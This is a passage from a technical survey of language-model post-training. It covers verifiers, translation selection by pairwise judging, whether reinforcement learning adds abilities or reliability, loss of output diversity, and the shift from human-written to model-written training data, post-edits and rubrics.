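The loop can improve only what its verifier measures, and verifiers vary greatly between tasks:

| Task | Common verifier | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Comparison with an answer key | Unsound reasoning, errors in the key |
| Code | Unit tests | Failures on untested inputs, insecure or untidy code |
| Translation | Metric or model judge | Errors of meaning in fluent text, good free translations |
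| Summaries | Rubric applied by a model judge | Important content left out of a long source |
| Open answers | Rubric or learned reward | Padding, persuasive mistakes |

Tests are the strongest of these for ordinary programs, but someone has to check the tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming contest problems whose official tests were not public and had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then selected those that exposed mistakes in incorrect submissions. The incorrect human programs were as useful here as the correct ones, even though the model never had to imitate either. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it had no reliable way to check them automatically.

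A rubric for summaries can cover whether the source supports each claim and whether the summary includes the main points. The first criterion suits a model judge better because the judge can check one claim at a time, while the second requires a view of the entire source. Training on summaries selected by the first criterion would teach a model to avoid the kind of invented details it learns to add from XSum's references, but it could also reward short summaries that leave out anything difficult.

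### Refining and voting on translations

For translation, a better verifier may be a judge that compares outputs with each other instead of scoring them one by one. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam system that uses such a judge to improve translations without any training. A model translates a text and then tries seven times in a row to improve its latest version. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compares every pair of the eight versions.

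A translation gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat, and the one with the highest total is chosen. The judge compares every pair in both orders because its verdict sometimes changes with the order. For Chinese, this happened in 13.5% of cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 51.4% with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With both orders, eight versions need 56 comparisons. The full system does this for two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and then chooses between their winners, which takes 142 comparisons per text in total.

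To choose a judge, Wu and colleagues used the human scores from WMT 2025. They drew eight translations of each text at random and checked which one a judge or metric put first and how well its whole ranking matched the human one:

| | Chose the best, Chinese | Correlation, Chinese | Chose the best, Russian | Correlation, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 20.2% | 0.22 | 36.0% | 0.31 |
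| MetricX-24, scoring each separately | 18.2% | 0.02 | 17.5% | 0.06 |

A random choice among the eight translations would be right about 12.5% of the time. The metric's ranking is close to random in both languages, and the judge's is clearly better. But in Chinese, the judge's lead in finding the single best translation is only two points over 198 texts, which could be chance. The test was also easier in one respect than the judge's actual task, because translations by eight different systems probably differ more than eight successive versions by one model.

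The evidence for refining comes from an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini on six languages. With the same number of samples, refining and then selecting scored better than choosing among independent translations. The scores came from metrics related to the one that chose the outputs. The gain may well be real, because average scores over many texts are more reliable than scores for single texts, but no human evaluation confirmed it. In the final system, Gemini also judges its own translations against GPT-5.4's, so it may favor its own.

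A developer could avoid running 142 comparisons every time by training a model on the winning translations, much like single-round training on the best-scored translations. The model would also learn any bias in the judge.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A starting model can outperform its trained version when both make many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves 50 of them on half of its attempts and never solves the rest, so its average accuracy rises from 2% to 25%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model would solve about 99 problems at least once, while the trained model would solve only 50.

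Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a milder version of this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no SFT, then tested it on 120 AIME problems. In the third row of the table, the base model writes the text, but the trained model's token is used wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differ, which is at about 4% of positions.

| Problems solved within | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
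|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Mixture | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage disappears at 256 attempts, so it mainly gained reliability. A few choices account for most of that gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the improvement on single attempts. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the trained model's self-checks, made the base model worse.

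Sharpening the base model's existing preferences did not consistently improve results on these problems, so the trained model's choices provide something that concentrating probability alone doesn't. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that training created new ways of reasoning. The mixture's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could also be due to chance.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that training on rewards raised success within 32 attempts as well as within one, and concludes that the training expanded what the model could do. But the AIME model also led at 16 and 64 attempts before its lead vanished, so a gain within 32 attempts isn't enough to show that a model has new abilities. Stronger evidence would be a problem that the trained model solves but the starting model fails on even after a very large number of attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge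 in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a study of unusually long training on rewards, as claiming to have found such problems.

Controlled experiments help explain why the results differ. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build new abilities by getting better at sub-tasks it can already solve and combining them. *Primitives and Paths* shows a limit to this with three small models on artificial tasks. Some versions could carry out every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for training to reinforce. After modest supervised training on combined steps, training with rewards led to large gains.

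*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) used a task the base model could not do at all. Rewards maintained the model's ability to combine steps but didn't create it. That ability depended on whether the SFT examples required combining steps or could be solved by a shortcut. The paper suggests that earlier studies found larger gains because the models in those studies had already learned the relevant skills in general training.

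These findings are another reason to keep some human demonstrations, since even a mediocre one may help a model solve a problem for the first time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes a curriculum, which orders the training so that the model can learn to solve problems it currently can't.

### Loss of diversity

If this training makes a model's outputs less varied, the next round is less effective because the model's attempts are more likely to repeat the same mistake. In the AIME experiment, 16 attempts at a problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 afterwards. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0, and some of the lost answers were presumably wrong.

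Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much 16 outputs for the same input differed in meaning, and averaged the results over 15 tasks, including summarisation, code and creative writing. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

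| | SFT | DPO | Rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct version | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Rewards only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The biggest loss of variety came from SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from that model but recovered some variety during SFT on data from more sources. Replacing varied human references with the outputs of one or two models may therefore make a model's writing much more uniform, though the study has no comparison version fine-tuned mainly on human references.

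The 93% for rewards alone may be high partly because training changed these versions so little that they kept their variety. On school mathematics, they were right on 49% to 61% of first attempts, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think version.

Some of the variety a model loses consists of wrong answers, so the loss isn't always bad. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss separately among correct outputs. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% of the loss remained among correct programs, so most of it came from removing failures. On instruction following, 83% remained. In creative writing, a model judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories had lost 63% of their variety.

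## How laboratories and evaluation campaigns now use human writing

Meta was already cutting back on human demonstrations in 2023. For Llama 2, it set aside millions of examples from public datasets because a few thousand better ones from its own annotators gave better results. It stopped collecting these demonstrations after 27,540, according to *Llama 2* (2023). To check their quality, the researchers compared 180 human answers with answers from the model trained on the demonstrations, and were surprised to find that the model's were "often competitive". They shifted their effort to collecting preferences, gathering about 1.4 million comparisons in which an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two model answers.

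The check supports Meta's decision to stop collecting demonstrations, since more of the same quality would probably have taught the model little. It isn't evidence that the model had overtaken its annotators, because successful imitation should produce a rough tie. Meta also gave no score for the comparison and did not describe it as blind.

### Less human text in training

Developers' reports since then describe a large shift towards model-written training text. These reports are weak evidence that model-written text is better than human text, because developers rarely train a second model on human text for comparison, and they choose which details to publish.

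Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples to align its Nemotron-4 model, and its own pipeline generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) attributes this choice to the cost of human data and the declining usefulness of existing datasets with suitable licences. Nvidia used half of the human examples for SFT and the other half to train a reward model, which then filtered model-written dialogues and chose the preferred response in many preference pairs.

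Nvidia generated the first dialogues with Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model than the one it eventually trained. It concludes that a student model isn't bound by its teacher's ability. This is consistent with the limit on imitation, because the student started from a stronger base model and also learned from filtered data and preference pairs.

Meta also fine-tuned Llama 3 mostly on data from models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For each prompt that Meta had gathered during human annotation, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model picked one to train on. Annotations by linguists and native speakers made up 2.4% of the multilingual data and were mostly prompts. The share of human-written targets may have been higher, because another 44.2% came from existing language datasets, including published translations.

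Laboratories made some of these choices more for practical reasons than for quality. Meta considered it impractical to have people read very long documents, so a model summarised them in pieces and then summarised the summaries. Yet in the 2026 summarisation study by Liu and colleagues, people had their clearest advantage on long documents. Meta also found that training its largest model on code the model had written didn't help and could make it worse. To address this, Meta ran the programs and kept only examples that passed all its checks.

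The human share of more recent training sets is harder to trace. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes open datasets supplemented with examples generated using DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had people rewrite or check some of the model's reasoning. *Motif 3* (2026) relies mainly on datasets from Nvidia's Nemotron family. A developer who reuses a dataset inherits its mixture of human and model text, which dataset names alone don't show.

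Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that Cohere used human translations as parallel training data for its translation system only in the first of five stages. Later stages used translations that models wrote and other models selected or corrected. The developers also used human translations to filter documents, dropping a document as too easy if an automatic judge preferred an early model's draft to the human version.

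The system's average score from a model judge rose from 71.3 after the first stage to 81.8 after the last. The same kind of judge had selected much of the training data, so part of the gain may come from fitting the system to that judge's scoring. On a different test set, scored with XCOMET, the finished system got 80.6 and Command A+, the general model it was built on, got 81.0. Cohere reports no results for a version that kept using human translations throughout, so these results don't show how dropping them affected translation quality.

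### Experts and annotators who start from model text

Annotators now often edit a model's text instead of writing their own. For Llama 3, they chose the better of two answers and could then improve it themselves or tell the model how to improve it. Meta ranked the edited answer above the original in its training data, which is correct only if the edit was an improvement.

The assumption that human-written answers are better than models' answers has become less safe, even when experts write them. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Physicians also wrote answers, some without AI help and others starting from models' answers. Those who started from models' answers could improve on the ones from OpenAI's 2024 models but not on the ones from its spring 2025 models. Scoring by criteria rewards an answer for covering many points,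 and physicians don't normally write long chat replies, so the result is only weak evidence of who would make the better decision with a patient.

Some annotators use models when they are supposed to write unaided. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers summarising research abstracts had used a language model. The study covered one task soon after ChatGPT's release, so the figure may be very different elsewhere. If a developer buys human references and receives another model's output, comparing a model with them no longer measures what people can do. The developer also pays human prices for text that a model could have supplied directly.

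### Post-edited references

For its 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to post-edit machine translations and left many language pairs without any human reference. It labels each reference in the test data as human, post-edited or "pseudo" (automatically generated).

Post-editing should reduce errors, because a translator can keep what is right and spend the time fixing what is wrong. But the translator may also keep phrases that are merely acceptable. This makes the reference more like the model's own writing, so systems that write similarly get higher scores from metrics that compare wording.

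Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the errors that WMT's evaluators marked in all three kinds of text:

| Kind of reference | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Human post-editing | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Pseudo-references | 1.58 | 0.55 |

Post-edited translations had a third fewer errors but slightly more major ones. This could be because editors fix small slips but miss mistakes of meaning in fluent text. But the evaluators did not score all three on the same segments, so the small difference in major errors could come from the texts.

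Translation from scratch ranked first in the overall human scores. Post-editing ranked eighth when segments were weighted equally and second when documents were weighted equally. The model judge that Kim and colleagues used had strongly favoured post-edited text, and the human scores suggest it was penalising freer translations.

Human translators placed first, but the best systems were probably close to them. The pseudo-references trailed human translation from scratch by 5.7 points on the segments they shared, and trailed six of the strongest systems by an average of 5.9 points on a larger set of segments.

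To build the pseudo-references, Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate each document in up to 26 configurations and used reference-free metrics to select among the results. At first, a language identifier flagged the selected text as being in the wrong language for 154 of 3,277 documents, including 51 where the text was in Russian instead of Kazakh. Adding a penalty for the wrong language fixed this. But the metrics also gave two specialised translation models scores that were too high, and selected translations from the smaller open models received human scores 14 to 17 points below those of the strongest systems.

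Even so, the pseudo-references were useful for ranking. When Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by how closely their wording matched the references, the agreement with the human ranking was 0.83 with pseudo-references and 0.82 with translations that humans wrote from scratch. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the pseudo-references, was the exception. It matched them more closely than any other system did, but human evaluators ranked it only eighth.

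Post-edits also go out of date. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied English–Hindi translations at Amazon, where people had corrected the output of an older system. The corrected text was closer in wording to the older system's output in 55% of segments and to the output of a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, in 24%. The researchers then trained the newer model on the post-edits in several ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each translation passed seven quality checks:

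| Training | Change in share passing all checks | BLEU against post-edits |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 37.4 |
| SFT on post-edits | +1.8 points | 45.8 |
| DPO, post-edit preferred to old output | −0.4 | 39.1 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | 36.4 |

SFT made the translations much more similar to the post-edits but hardly any better. The best method had the lowest BLEU score, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen the wrong model.

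StalePO treats a post-edit as better than the old system's output, but not as a target. It tends to lower the probability of both, and lowers the old output's probability more. One penalty applies if the model becomes less likely to write its own original translation, and another limits changes at each token. The model can thus learn what the editors were correcting without learning to write like the old system. Amazon had selected post-edits that made the Hindi more conversational or fixed its punctuation, and most of the gains were in style and fluency.

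Professional translators confirmed a gain of 13.8 percentage points in the pass rate on 2,000 segments, although the share passing the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points. Amazon did not publish the pass rates themselves because of company policy, so readers cannot tell whether the rate rose from, for example, 10% to 24% or from 80% to 94%.

### New tasks, tone and variety

People still contribute most directly where a model has little experience. To teach Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine, Meta relied on human annotations after some initial training on model-written examples. Annotators compared two messages at each step and edited one if both had serious problems. Meta trained most other skills on selected outputs from the model itself, but this did not improve tool use. As the model improved, the annotators moved from single tool calls to dialogues and then to tasks with several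 steps.

Human text can also supply a tone that model outputs lack. Early human evaluations of Cohere's system found problems with formality and idioms. To improve formality, the developers collected social media text in eight languages and had a model translate it into English. They then trained the system to produce the original text from the translation, with an instruction about how formal to be. This let the system learn from how people address each other without commissioned translations.

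Meta mostly avoided machine-translated text when it fine-tuned Llama 3 in languages other than English, because such text can sound translated and carry assumptions from English-speaking culture. It made an exception for mathematics problems because their language is simple. An abstract from the Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026) reports that AI-generated text is clearly separate from human text and more homogeneous across models, so human text can also add variety.

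### Quality and intended conduct

The Llama 2 report prints two demonstrations that together show why a human reference can be useful even when a model writes better. In one, an annotator answers a request for a poem about the first ten elements with lines such as "More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make". A current model could easily write a better poem and would gain little from training on this one. In the other, a user asks for a brutal, sweary roast, and the annotator declines and suggests constructive feedback instead.

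The refusal shows the model what Meta wanted it to do, even if a model's roast might be wittier, closer to what the user asked for, and preferred by a judge of writing. Another developer might decide that a roast is harmless and write the opposite demonstration. Both demonstrations could be good references for their developers' own models, because each reflects a decision about conduct that a model can't work out from the quality of the text.

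Meta collected separate preferences for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model on each. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, so the annotator could only choose the less bad one. An annotator who writes a demonstration can instead show what a safe answer looks like.

The same distinction applies to harmless requests. To teach its translation system to follow glossaries, Cohere had a model rewrite reference translations with different but equally valid terms. It then trained the system on prompts that included a glossary of the new terms, with the rewritten translation as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. The original was just as good a translation, but it didn't follow the glossary.

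People can also state the behaviour they want as a rule and have a model write the responses. Meta wanted Llama 3 to admit when it didn't know something, so it generated questions from the model's training text, sampled the model's answers, and had a model write a refusal wherever the answers were consistently wrong. Nvidia took a few human-written examples of tasks its model couldn't do, such as those needing internet access, and had a model write many more, with refusals. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and is then trained on the revisions.

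Rubrics make such rules easier to use as rewards. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for a clear explanation, so a clumsy answer with the right advice would outscore an elegant one without it. Training on that reward teaches the model to give the advice without copying the clumsy wording. Developers can also use rubrics to choose texts for SFT. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study of programming agents in which selecting training examples by rubric worked significantly better than selecting them by final result alone.

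*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites the view that human feedback is especially useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". For example, an annotator may recognise a condescending answer at once but be unable to write a rule that catches every case. Examples and comparisons can cover cases that written rules miss, even if the examples are not especially well written.

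Models have begun to write the rubrics too. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, using automatically generated rubrics for rewards. On 500 other prompts, this model scored higher than one trained with rubrics from a competing automatic method. The final scores came from expert-written rubrics, but the experiment didn't include a model trained with them, so it doesn't show whether generated rubrics can replace them in training.

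*Writer-R1* (2026) compares model-written and human-written criteria for creative and other open-ended writing. Three versions of DeepSeek-V3 revised their texts using criteria from either a 4-billion-parameter model or human curators. With the model's criteria, one version scored the same as with the human criteria, and the other two scored 0.022 and 0.026 higher. Models may therefore replace people as the source of criteria for good writing, as with references. A model can also draft rules of conduct, such as when to refuse, but a high score for a draft doesn't settle whether the developer should adopt it.
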